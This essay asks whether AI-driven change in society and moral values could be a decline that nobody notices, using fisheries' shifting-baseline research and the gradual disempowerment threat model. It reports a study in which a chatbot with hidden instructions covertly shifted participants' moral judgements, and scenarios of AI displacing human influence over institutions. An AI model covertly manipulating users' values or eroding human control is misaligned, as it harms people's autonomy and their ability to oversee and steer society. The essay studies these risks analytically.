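# Whether social and value change under AI can count as an unnoticed decline

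## The question and the ideas behind it

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces their participation. It is one of several warnings that AI could cause catastrophe through many small changes rather than a sudden takeover. Anyone who gives such a warning has to explain why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. One possible explanation comes from the study of fisheries, where each generation of scientists tends to treat the fish stock it first knew as normal. How well that explanation applies to societies is less clear than it may look.

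If a cod stock fell by nine tenths over forty years, and over the same period most people in a society came to ask an AI for moral advice, researchers could measure both changes. For fish, they combine surveys with catch records, as in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), which has estimates back to 1954. Researchers have also begun to measure how people seek advice from AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often people treat a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) as an authority on subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. The habit grew between 2023 and 2026 in 68,000 prompts from public datasets, and 140,000 prompts donated by 52 volunteers showed a similar trend. People were often unaware of how much they did it.

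The United States is still far from the imagined society. When Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, about a quarter used chatbots daily and one in ten used them for emotional support. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 6% of those it reviewed, users asked for personal advice, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. More than half of these conversations concerned health or careers, so the share about right and wrong was probably smaller. Asking for personal advice is more common among frequent users. Most of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used chatbots several times a week or more, and 45% of all participants asked for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week.

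The two cases differ in whether people agree that the change is bad. Hardly anyone thinks it good to lose nine tenths of the cod, but opinion on AI advice is divided. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help the people who use them for social and mental health support. Yet Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* describes a British poll in which more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. The polls covered different questions and different groups, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But a country could collect such figures for forty years without its people agreeing on whether it had declined. Anthropic concedes that what good guidance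 from AI means, and how to measure it, remain open questions.

The fisheries idea goes back to 1995, when the biologist Daniel Pauly described how fisheries scientists assess changes in the abundance of fish. Each generation of scientists takes the conditions it first encountered as its baseline and tends to ignore earlier baselines. As the stock shrinks, each generation starts from a lower baseline, so the total loss looks smaller than it is.

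### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out a detailed case that people could lose control of their civilisation slowly. They call a system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI systems. Their argument has six steps:

1. People take part in large systems such as economies and governments, and these systems broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
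2. Two things keep the systems aligned. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human labour and thought, which ties them to the people they depend on. That dependence is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
3. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
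4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. The systems are interdependent, so misalignment in one makes it worse in others. Economic power can buy influence over regulation, for example, and favourable regulation then adds to economic power.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe, an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential.

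The argument depends mostly on the step from lost work to lost influence, which Kulveit and colleagues make separately for the economy, the state and culture. About 60% of US output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Firms serve ordinary people because ordinary people have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. If AI does the work, wages disappear and firms have less reason to care what workers want to buy. States have needed citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments funded by oil revenue already depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. In culture, ideas that badly damaged the communities holding them usually disappeared when those communities lost out to others. An idea that AI systems can copy and spread by themselves would not need a human community to survive.

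None of this requires an AI that wants power. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision risks losing business to one that doesn't, and a state that does the same risks falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also rely on these pressures in their main answer to the objection that people would notice and coordinate. They argue that the pressures on each system spill into the others, so people can't easily use one system to rescue another. They add that the harms may be hard to recognise in advance, and quote the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's comparison with a boiling frog. A shifting baseline is one possible reason for this difficulty.

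The claim that influence follows usefulness is open to doubt, since retired people do little paid work but still vote, own property and often live well. A defender of the argument can answer that pensions and property rights rest on governments that still need working citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong starting position. The example is good evidence that wealth alone doesn't preserve power, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks losing influence is always bad, since few people now mourn the aristocracy's power. The natural reply is that other people gained what the aristocrats lost, while in gradual disempowerment any large group of humans may not gain anything. Some critics would respond that the interests of AI systems may also count.

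How bad the outcome is depends on how far the process goes. Under what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, which nearly any moral view would condemn. Under relative disempowerment, people may be wealthier than they are today while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a culture that runs mostly through AI as "not obviously bad in and of itself", though it would leave people far less able to steer it. But they describe the economic counterpart as an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards never fall below present levels. The relative stage would presumably come first, when a warning could still do some good. People are therefore most likely to disagree about whether a change is a decline when they most need to recognise one.

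Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an earlier version of the story in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, much easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure, such as less crime. He expected institutions to optimise these measures until they no longer matched what people cared about. Police, for example, might reduce complaints by suppressing them. Human reasoning would gradually lose its influence over society's course. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", in contrast to the essay's other scenario, "going out with a bang", which ends in sudden breakdown. There might never be a consensus that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and intellectual elites would be unsure whether the situation was good or bad. This uncertainty goes beyond Pauly's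 idea, in which biologists misjudge the size of a change. Christiano's elites could judge the size correctly and still not know whether the change was good.

### Describing a change and judging it

A descriptive claim is about how things are or how they have changed. An evaluative claim ranks one condition above another. "The cod stock fell by nine tenths" is descriptive, and "the fall was a disaster" is evaluative. Evidence for the first supports the second only when combined with a rule for what makes one condition better than another. With cod, the rule is so widely shared that people rarely state it.

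Any claim of decline needs a reference state and a standard of evaluation. The reference state is the condition against which someone measures the change. It can be a past condition or a counterfactual one, meaning one that would have held if something had gone differently, such as the same society without AI. The standard of evaluation is the rule for deciding which of two conditions is better. A decline is a change from the reference state that is for the worse by that standard. A shifting baseline occurs when people replace an earlier reference state with a later one and so underestimate the total change.

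People can disagree about whether something has declined because they use different reference states or because they value different things. Invented numbers can illustrate both cases. Suppose a cod stock stood at 1,000 kilotonnes in 1960, 100 in 1995 and 300 today. It has fallen by 70% since 1960 but tripled since 1995. People who quote these figures may agree that more cod is better and disagree only about the reference state, which old records can help with. Now suppose the share of people who ask an AI for moral advice has risen from 5% to 60%, and everyone accepts both the figures and the starting year. Someone who thinks people should work out moral questions for themselves sees a decline. Someone who cares mainly about how people end up treating one another will first want to know how good the advice is. More records of the starting year wouldn't resolve this disagreement.

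The same gap appears in real data. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to push low ratings up and high ratings down. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings stayed near 5.4 for acts that participants discussed with a second chatbot, which avoided talking about morality.

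The sample is small, and ordinary chatbots don't usually have hidden instructions to change someone's moral views. The design also pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate again, although Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled out this explanation. If the shifts are real, the ratings before the conversation provide a clear reference state, but the data contain no standard for judging whether 4.7 is a better answer than 3.2. The chatbot also moved the same people toward strictness on some acts and leniency on others. Teng and colleagues call the prospect of people absorbing moral values from AI alarming, partly because participants seemed unaware of the attempt to influence them. That objection is to how the views changed, and it would apply in either direction.

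People often conflate the two inputs by picking a reference state and treating it as the level that society ought to keep or restore, which makes it a normative baseline. A writer who refers to the "erosion" of human influence has already done this, because the word implies both that influence has fallen and that the fall is bad. Human influence can be defined purely descriptively, as the degree to which outcomes would differ if people wanted or did something different. It is hard to measure, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that for many systems they lack external reference points for measuring alignment. Whether influence has fallen is still in principle a matter of fact, but calling the fall a catastrophe requires a standard for judging it.

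Kulveit and colleagues mostly use what humans want as their standard, and they leave aside whether present systems are ethical or just. They acknowledge that culture shapes what people want. For example, many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western view of individual freedom as a central source of human flourishing wrong or incomprehensible. They respond that one can still analyse how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That may well be true, but welfare is a different standard from what people want. The standard also differs between versions of their abstract. One refers to implicit alignment with "human interests", while the conference version, *Position* (2025), refers to "human preferences". A person can prefer something that is against their interests, so the two phrases could lead to opposite judgements of the same change.

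A change in values can also alter the standard by which people judge that change. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026) describes a Wharton business school study which found that most people would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, but that attitudes change once they see how good the advice can be. One observer will conclude that these people learned something, and another that exposure wore down a sensible reluctance. A better record of the past, the usual remedy for a shifting baseline, would show both observers how far attitudes had moved but would not settle their disagreement.

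When writers on AI use shifting-baseline reasoning to argue that a society is declining unnoticed, do they assume a normative baseline that others have good grounds to dispute? If so, does that make it harder to test the gradual-failure claim that AI could cause a catastrophic loss through many small changes, without a sudden takeover?

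## How fisheries science tells a decline from a change

In a one-page paper, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), Pauly argued that each generation of scientists treats the state of the sea at the start of its own experience as normal. Scientists can make this mistake even when they read their data correctly. Pauly concluded that they will underestimate the losses from overfishing and set recovery targets too low.

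Pauly's remedy was to treat old anecdotes as data, as astronomers do with ancient reports of sunspots and comets. One such anecdote came from a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel in the 1920s in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. Bluefin tuna kept swimming into his nets, which annoyed him. By the 1990s bluefin had disappeared from much of the region.

An invented stock shows how the error builds up. It starts at 100,000 tonnes and loses 30% during each of three generations of scientists.

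| Generation | Stock at start (tonnes) | Stock at end (tonnes) | Loss this generation sees | Loss since the beginning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 70,000 | 49,000 | 30% | 51% |
| Third | 49,000 | 34,300 | 30% | 66% |

The total loss is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, rather than 90%, because each generation takes its 30% from a smaller stock. Measured in tonnes, the losses shrink from 30,000 to 21,000 to 14,700, so the problem might seem to be easing. If the third generation restored everything it remembered, it would stop at 49,000 tonnes, less than half the original stock. Laws sometimes include this mistake. The Solutions Journal describes many cases in which the law requires managers to rebuild a stock to its level of about 20 years earlier, when it was already depleted.

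The three records are easy to combine because each generation weighed the same thing in the same unit. Once someone finds the older figures, they can correct the error with multiplication alone.

### Evidence from fishers

Pauly's essay described the syndrome but didn't test for it. Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues tested for it in *Rapidly Shifting Environmental Baselines among Fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005). They surveyed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations, in a region where fish populations had fallen steeply over about 60 years. They asked which species and fishing sites had been depleted, and how many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, each fisher had caught on their best day. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted sites as young fishers did. They had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best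 day. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although this was within living memory.

The catches are evidence about the fish, while the lists of depleted species and sites are evidence about what people know. A shifting baseline requires both a decline in the fish and a loss of knowledge about how plentiful they were. If young fishers caught less but knew what their grandparents had caught, the stock would have declined without anyone's baseline shifting.

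Best-day catches are an imperfect measure of how many fish there are. Someone who has fished for forty years has had more chances of an exceptional day than someone who has fished for five, so older people would report bigger records even if the stock were stable. People also exaggerate. But longer careers and exaggeration alone would be unlikely to explain a 25-fold gap, and other evidence also suggests a decline.

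Large predators such as Gulf grouper were among the most important catches in the Gulf of California in the 1970s but had become rare by 2000, according to Scripps' *Study Reveals Impacts of Fisheries on Gulf of California Coastal Marine Ecosystems*.

The gap between generations was smaller in Cabo Verde, off West Africa. Mongabay's *Shifting baselines in Cabo Verde after 50 years of declining fish stocks* (2024) reports median best-day catches of 200 kg among fishers aged 50 or over, 75 kg among the middle-aged and 52 kg among those under 30. Extra years at sea could explain much of the difference between 52 and 75 kg, but probably not the jump to 200. Official statistics don't settle the matter because they conflict. *Local knowledge and official landing data point ...* notes that since 2005 the UN's food agency has reported twice as much catch for the country as its own fisheries institute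 has.

In 1903 an Australian fisheries official, H. C. Dannevig, asked fishers whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off, and found that their answers changed steadily with age. Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) describe this episode in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, but also point out that there is little evidence on why baselines shift and why the shifts go unnoticed. Some research has found that these shifts have little or no influence on how people perceive environmental change.

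A failure to stop a decline also does not prove that nobody noticed it. Fishing continued in North America even though some people had evidently noticed the decline of its marine resources. Alagona, Sandlos and Wiersma (2012) observe in *Past Imperfect* that writers have been noting this decline for four centuries, while others insisted that the fish were inexhaustible.

### Estimating a stock that nobody counted

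Surveys rarely predate heavy fishing, so researchers have to reconstruct the reference state from whatever evidence survives. *Historical photos reveal dramatic declines in Florida's goliath grouper populations* analyses more than 1,000 fish in photographs of charter-boat catches. In the 1950s, boats came back with more groupers than passengers. By 1979, the average number of groupers per trip had fallen by a factor of four. Goliath grouper have since increased in south Florida, but compared with the catches in the photographs, that increase may not amount to a recovery.

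Written records can serve the same purpose. The Encyclopedia of Puget Sound quotes a nineteenth-century account of herring catches of 200 to 300 barrels a night between 1869 and 1877, and of about 20 barrels on the best nights afterwards. Researchers can also compare places instead of dates, using a marine reserve or a remote coast as a stand-in for the unfished past. But no two places are quite alike, and climate change affects reserves too.

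To estimate past salmon runs in the rivers of coastal Oregon, scientists used cannery records and estimates of how many Native Americans lived there and how much salmon they ate. *Anticipatory practices* (Hirsch 2019) describes this work alongside similar efforts for the Columbia River, and reports estimates that put wild runs at between 0.4% and 15.4% of their 1850 level. The range is wide, but even its upper end means a loss of more than 84%. A reference state can therefore be too vague to serve as a target and still show that the fish declined.

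### Unfished biomass

Fisheries managers often need a single number for the reference state, and a common choice is unfished biomass, written B0. This is the total weight of fish that a stock would average over the long run if nobody fished it. Managers often count only the fish old enough to spawn. Scientists estimate B0 with a population model, which in a simple version looks like this:

B(t+1) = B(t) + r × B(t) × (1 − B(t)/B0) − C(t)

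B(t) is the biomass in year t, C(t) is that year's catch, and r is the rate at which a very small stock would grow. The middle term is natural growth, which falls to zero as the stock approaches B0 and runs short of food or space. Scientists enter the recorded catches and look for the values of r and B0 that best reproduce the rises and falls in their survey data. If the model is roughly right, they can estimate B0 even for a stock that nobody saw before it was fished.

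The equation also shows why managers don't usually try to keep a stock at B0. Suppose B0 is 100,000 tonnes and r is 0.4. At 100,000 tonnes the stock has no net growth, so any regular catch will shrink it. At 50,000 tonnes it grows by 10,000 tonnes a year, the highest rate possible, so fishers can take that much every year without shrinking the stock further. Australian harvest strategies accordingly aim for 48% of B0 and set a lower limit at 20%, according to FRDC, the country's fisheries research corporation. For New Zealand, Neubauer (2025) used simulations to compare targets of 40%, 55% and 70%.

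After two generations of losses, the invented stock in the table stood at 49% of its original size, almost exactly where an Australian manager would want it. Someone who judges the fishery by its sustainable catch would say that the first two generations improved it. They would say the third did some harm, because it left a stock of 34,300 tonnes, where annual growth is lower, at about 9,000 tonnes. Someone who cares about the abundance of sea life would count all three generations as losses. The two agree on every figure and on the reference state. If the stock fell to 10,000 tonnes, growth would drop to 3,600 tonnes a year and both would call it a decline. This helps explain why there is so little argument about the collapse of a cod stock, since a loss of nine tenths is a decline by most of the standards people actually hold.

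### A reference state that never existed

B0 works best when conditions in the sea are stable. If warming water leaves less food for young fish, a stock can shrink with no fishing at all, and managers who compare it with the old B0 will blame fishing for the whole loss. Some scientists therefore use "dynamic B0", the stock size they would expect today if there had been no fishing. NEFMC's *Reference Point Definitions* (2026), prepared for a New England Fishery Management Council workshop, describes the method as using the parameters of a stock's assessment model to predict the stock's abundance without fishing. Scientists fit the model to the real history, including the good and bad years for young fish, and then run it again with every catch set to zero.

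Suppose a stock is 30,000 tonnes and its B0 is 100,000, but in today's warmer water an unfished stock would reach only 50,000. The stock is then at 30% of B0 and 60% of dynamic B0. Warmer water accounts for 50,000 of the missing 70,000 tonnes, and fishing accounts for the other 20,000.

Dynamic B0 is a counterfactual estimate of how large a fish stock would be today if it had never been fished. That makes it better for working out what fishing did than a description of the sea before fishing began, which is how people often treat B0. Anyone who wants to attribute a social change to AI will need a similar estimate of what society would be like now without AI.

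Dynamic B0 depends heavily on the model. When scientists rerun history without fishing, they assume that the good and bad years for young fish would have happened anyway. If heavy fishing helped cause the bad years, they will attribute that damage to the environment, and their estimate of dynamic B0 will be too low, making a depleted stock look healthier than it is.

Lowering the reference state as the sea gets poorer differs from what Pauly warned against because managers do it openly, for a stated cause, and keep the old figure on record. FRDC argues that keeping B0 fixed can lead managers to overfish a stock that has become less productive, or to catch too little from one that has become more so. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) compared harvest policies for three stocks and found that adaptive ones could better maintain biomass in poor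 periods and raise catches in good ones. Neubauer also explored a compromise in which the target moves with conditions but the lower limit stays fixed, so that managers could accept a poorer sea and still limit how far a stock is depleted.

### What the records cannot decide

So far the only disputed choice has been between catch and abundance. People who restore rivers, forests and animal populations face a harder choice, because they have to decide which past, if any, to aim for. Alagona and colleagues argue that historical baselines make poor targets for restoration.

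Part of their case is that evidence of past abundance can be unreliable. In the 1920s the naturalist Ernest Thompson Seton estimated that 65 million bison had lived in North America before Europeans arrived. He combined explorers' accounts with the density of livestock on the same land, then extrapolated across the bison's presumed range. But explorers often wrote to serve political or institutional aims. Some may also have seen unusually large herds because Indigenous people had been hunting less in the preceding decades. In that case, even a perfect count would have recorded a temporary peak.

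Better evidence wouldn't remove the other difficulty, which is that ecosystems have always changed. In the most productive streams of southern California, the number of steelhead trout returning to spawn may have varied by as much as 100,000-fold from year to year. Any single figure for the historical population is then close to arbitrary, yet recovery programmes often need one. The choice of which date to restore is just as open, because pollen can show what grew at each date but can't settle which one to aim for. Many North American projects aim for conditions just before European contact, but people had been changing the land long before that. Researchers found ash and maize pollen about 4,000 years old beneath a Panamanian jungle that others had believed untouched. Supporters of "Pleistocene rewilding" would go back 13,000 years and bring in African and Asian animals to replace mammoths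 and sabre-toothed cats.

Kopf, Finlayson and colleagues (2015), in *Anthropocene Baselines*, respond by proposing new points of reference for ecosystems that people now dominate. (The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period of large-scale human influence on the planet.) Many of these ecosystems cannot or will not return to their historical range of conditions, so Kopf and colleagues would manage them for social and ecological sustainability, while still valuing the remnants of older ecosystems. This is a realistic goal for managers, but sustainability is a standard for judging an ecosystem, not a reference state to compare it with. A badly depleted bay could meet that standard for centuries, and a manager who didn't know the bay's past could not tell what it had lost.

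That is the main reason to keep historical reference states, and Alagona and colleagues accept it themselves. They want the past to inform decisions without determining them, and they worry that managers who look only forward will have nothing to guide their goals. The history of oyster reefs in southern Australia supports their view. The reefs had almost disappeared, and people had forgotten how extensive they once were. After researchers documented the loss, governments and private funders paid for restoration, and by 2023 there were more than 40 shellfish reef projects across five states, as Alleway and colleagues report. Managers of Australian snapper also moved the start of their stock model earlier, after researchers reconstructed catches from up to 60 years before the previous start.

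The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Kopf and colleagues object to treating a historical state as a normative baseline, whereas Pauly's argument needs only a state to compare against. The Mannahatta Project, which Alagona and colleagues discuss, used a historical state only as a reference. Its researchers spent a decade reconstructing Manhattan's landscape as it was before Henry Hudson arrived in 1609, but they never proposed restoring it. They wanted New Yorkers to think about what kind of city they would like in the future.

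The official recovery goal for salmon in the Columbia River depends on choices that are easy to miss. Scientists can estimate how many salmon return each year and, with more difficulty, how many returned in 1850 or 1900, but which year to use as the baseline is a choice. The target is also a choice. Hirsch explains that the recovery goal already allows for logging, farming and cities, so the baseline leaves out much of what the river lost before the dams and from causes other than the dams. A run could meet the legal goal and remain far below its 1850 level. The Encyclopedia of Puget Sound describes a similar case. More than 80% of the sound's tidal marsh has disappeared since 1850, and how much to restore is a matter for negotiation, with no single correct answer.

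Choosing a reference state also means deciding whose use of the water and land matters, which more accurate counts of fish or trees can't settle. Alleway and colleagues argue that the idea of a "pristine" past has helped to justify taking land from Indigenous people by leaving out that they had lived there and looked after it. If the reference state is a sea without people, all fishing counts as damage, including fishing that a community sustained for centuries, but if it is the sea as that community used it, the damage begins when others arrived. Similarly, people in former mining towns sometimes object to restoration because it would erase the traces of their own work.

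The fish case is therefore less objective than it looks, but it has two advantages that a case about values may lack. A tonne of cod is the same quantity in 1920 as in 2020, whatever people expect to catch. And once someone has picked a standard, such as abundance or sustainable catch, they can apply it unchanged to both dates, because losing cod doesn't alter what the standard means. The observers' expectations have changed, but an old photograph can correct those. Standards for judging fish stocks can change too. The mackerel fisher in the Kattegat had no market for bluefin tuna and thought them a nuisance, while Pauly's readers saw their disappearance as a loss. When people's values change, the standard they use to judge that change may change as well.

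## Progress, neutral drift and loss in values

A value change is a lasting change in what people or institutions hold to be good, right or important. Given a reference state and a standard of evaluation, the change is progress if the later values are better by that standard, a loss if they are worse, and neutral drift if they are neither.

Someone who calls a change neutral is claiming that the standard favours neither condition, and that claim needs an argument, just as a claim of progress or loss does. People sometimes treat neutral drift as the cautious default when nobody has established progress or loss, but saying that a change is neutral is different from saying that one can't tell.

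"Neither better nor worse" can also mean either that the old and new values are equally good, or that each is better in some respect and the standard gives no way to weigh those respects against each other. Philosophers distinguish these cases by imagining a slight improvement to one set of values. If the two sets were equally good, the improved one would now be better. If it still isn't better, the standard doesn't rank them.

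### The end of duelling

In March 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then Britain's prime minister, fought a pistol duel with the Earl of Winchilsea, who had publicly accused him of plotting against the Protestant constitution. Wellington missed, and Winchilsea fired into the air and then apologised. Within a generation or so, British gentlemen had all but stopped duelling. Under the honour code, a gentleman who let a serious insult pass deserved the contempt of his equals, so someone who accepted the code would see the end of duelling as an important loss. Most people today would see it as progress, because they think it is wrong to kill a man over an insult. The two sides can agree on how many duels took place and still disagree about whether the change was a decline.

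A rule about whose standard to use is hard to find, because nearly every lasting change in values will count as progress if people always judge by the later values, and as a loss if they always judge by the earlier ones. Even a revival of duelling would have counted as progress by the later values if it had lasted.

Duelling is an easier case than this suggests, because duellists had other values besides honour. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that the case against duelling was familiar long before the practice ended. Duelling was illegal, the churches condemned it, and it was a poor way to find out who was right. Many duellists accepted all this and fought anyway, so the end of duelling was an improvement by some of their own values. Appiah also argues that honour itself changed, until duelling looked ridiculous rather than noble. In other value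 changes, the old and new values may have much less in common.

### Accounts of moral progress

Philosophers have tried to say what moral progress is without assuming that the latest values are the best ones. Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), treats ethics as a social technology, a set of shared rules that early humans developed because their small groups kept breaking down when people failed to respond to one another's needs. A change is progress if it solves such problems better than the old rules did. Kitcher sees this as progress away from problems, so it doesn't require a final destination. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he adds a procedure in which people take complaints seriously and ask what everyone affected would agree to if they were well informed and tried to understand each other. Regress would include the return of a solved problem, or a society no longer listening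 to complaints it used to hear.

On this account, the end of duelling was progress if courts and public opinion could deal with insults with fewer deaths. It would have been regress if gentlemen had turned to ambushes and family feuds instead.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), focus on inclusiveness, the extension of moral standing to people and animals whom earlier moralities left out. Abolishing slavery is a central example. They argue that people are more open to outsiders when they feel safe, and that fear of disease, violence or scarcity can bring back narrower loyalties. They count it as regress to strip a group of standing it once had. They also count some other changes as progress, such as ceasing to condemn harmless behaviour. They don't think every extension of standing is an improvement, since people could extend it to something that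 doesn't merit it.

Moral realists, who believe that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, have a simpler definition of progress as movement towards those truths. Movement away from them would be regress even if everyone welcomed it. Michael Huemer has argued that the long and widespread trend towards liberal values is evidence that people are discovering moral truths, but rising wealth or the power of liberal countries might explain the trend just as well.

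The accounts agree about slavery but differ on newer questions. Suppose people came to grant moral standing to AI systems. Buchanan and Powell would count this as progress if the systems had the qualities that merit it, and as a mistake otherwise. Under Kitcher's procedure, people would first have to decide whether the systems are among those whose complaints count. On either account, the fact that more people had changed their minds would not show whether the change was progress.

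### How technologies change moral norms

A group of mostly Dutch philosophers has studied what Tsjalling Swierstra and others call technomoral change, in which technologies alter the moral norms people use to judge them. Swierstra worries that people tend to assess a future technology by present morals, even though the technology may change those morals. One proposed remedy is to write scenarios that start from current norms, introduce the technology and then follow the arguments it provokes.

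In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra list six ways technology can change values. It can add options, change the drawbacks of a decision, make new relationships possible, change what people expect within relationships, shift the balance of power, or alter how people perceive a situation. The contraceptive pill, for instance, lowered the risk of pregnancy from sex, which weakened one reason for condemning sex outside marriage. The effects can last for centuries. Economists have found less equal attitudes towards women among the descendants of societies that farmed with ploughs, which gave men's physical strength an advantage. Jeroen Hopster and colleagues discuss such cases in *Pistols, Pills, Pork and Ploughs* (2022) and ask when the changes amount to a moral revolution.

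Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina (2022) use John Dewey's pragmatism to explain value change. They see values as tools that people developed in earlier situations and carry into new ones. When a technology creates a situation that existing values don't fit, people adapt a value or develop a new one. In an earlier study of online reactions to Google Glass, which are glasses with a camera, Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek found people working out what privacy meant as they discussed the device.

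All of this describes how values change. Van de Poel and Kudina come closest to providing a standard for judging these changes, since a revised value can deal with a situation well or badly. But people have to decide what counts as dealing with it well, and they may use the revised value to do so.

### Random copying

Researchers in cultural evolution use "neutral" and "drift" in a technical sense. In their simplest model, each of N people holds one variant of a trait, such as a baby name or a pattern on a pot. Each round, every person copies someone chosen at random from the previous round or, with a small probability μ, invents a new variant. No variant is more attractive than any other, but their popularity still changes by chance.

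If a share p of people hold a variant, and inventions are rare enough to ignore, the expected share stays at p forever. The actual share wanders, and after t rounds its variance is

p(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^t]

With no inventions at all, one variant eventually takes over, and each variant's chance of winning equals its present share.

Under random copying, a few variants are very common, many are rare, and the list of the most popular ones changes at a fairly steady rate. R. Alexander Bentley, Matthew Hahn and Stephen Shennan (2004) found such lopsided distributions in American baby names, patent citations and prehistoric pottery. If people prefer whatever is already common, the leading variants take a larger share and stay popular for longer than under random copying. If people prefer a particular variant for its own sake, its share tends to rise along an S-shaped curve. Different processes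 can produce the same distribution at a single date, so a record of changes over time is better evidence.

Suppose 20 out of 100 people hold some view. After 20 rounds of random copying, the expected number is still 20, with a standard deviation of 17. If the view were 10% more likely to be copied than its rivals, the expected number would be about 63, which luck alone would rarely produce. With 10,000 people, the standard deviation under random copying falls to less than two percentage points, so luck has much less influence in a large population.

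In the imagined society, the share of people asking an AI for moral advice rose from 5% to 60% over forty years. Random copying couldn't explain that rise in a population of one million with one round of copying a year, because the standard deviation of the share after forty years would be about 0.14 percentage points. However, this calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to be copied. If millions of people took their moral views from a handful of AI models, the effective population in the formula would be closer to the number of models, and an accident in training one of them could shift opinion across a country.

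In the model, "neutral" means only that a variant's content doesn't affect its chance of being copied. Even a perfect statistical test for neutrality therefore couldn't show whether a change was good or bad. A cruel custom would count as neutral if it spread by random copying, and a harmless fashion would not if it spread because people liked it.

### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson uses "drift" in another sense. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and many blog posts, he argues that humans once lived in many small, varied societies, and that famine, disease and war eliminated those with harmful norms. There are now far fewer distinct cultures, and wealth and peace protect them from the results of their mistakes. Their values also change faster, partly because activists work to change them. Hanson expects values to move away from what would keep a society going, and points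 to low birth rates as the main evidence.

People who campaign for a cause, or join one because it persuades them, aren't copying at random. In Hanson's account, selection between whole societies is missing. Hanson also explicitly counts values as worse if they make a society less likely to survive and grow.

That standard looks attractive because it seems factual, but applying it requires several choices. With 1.4 children per woman, when about 2.1 would keep the population stable, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before, and the fifth is 13% of the original. People can agree on that calculation whether or not they approve of small families. They still have to choose whether a society survives as a population, a state, a language or a set of customs. They also have to choose a period, because a norm that helps over fifty years can be ruinous over five hundred. Even then,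 a norm's effect on survival may be hard to establish. German officers were still duelling in the early twentieth century, long after the British had stopped, and it would be hard to show that this difference affected which country survived.

Even after someone makes these choices, the ranking can conflict with almost everything else people care about. A society might last longer by enslaving its neighbours. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competitive pressure, a society that gave up human influence might also outlast its rivals. That would be progress by the standard of adaptiveness. Hanson could reply that a society has survived only if its people have, but his standard would then rest partly on concern for people.

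Adaptiveness makes more sense as a constraint. Most values need someone to hold them and act on them, so people with very different moral views all have a reason to worry about norms that would leave no one to hold those values. This is a reason to take Hanson's warning about birth rates seriously, but it doesn't justify ranking one society above another if both would survive.

### Mathematicians and AI proofs

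In July 2026 Hong Wang won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, largely for proving the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture with Joshua Zahl. The conjecture is about how much space it takes to turn a needle in every direction. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that on 6 October OpenAI released AI proofs of the conjecture in two further settings, one in four dimensions. A week after the release, IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) reported the reaction of Hugo Duminil-Copin, who also feared that the mass release of proofs would discourage young researchers.

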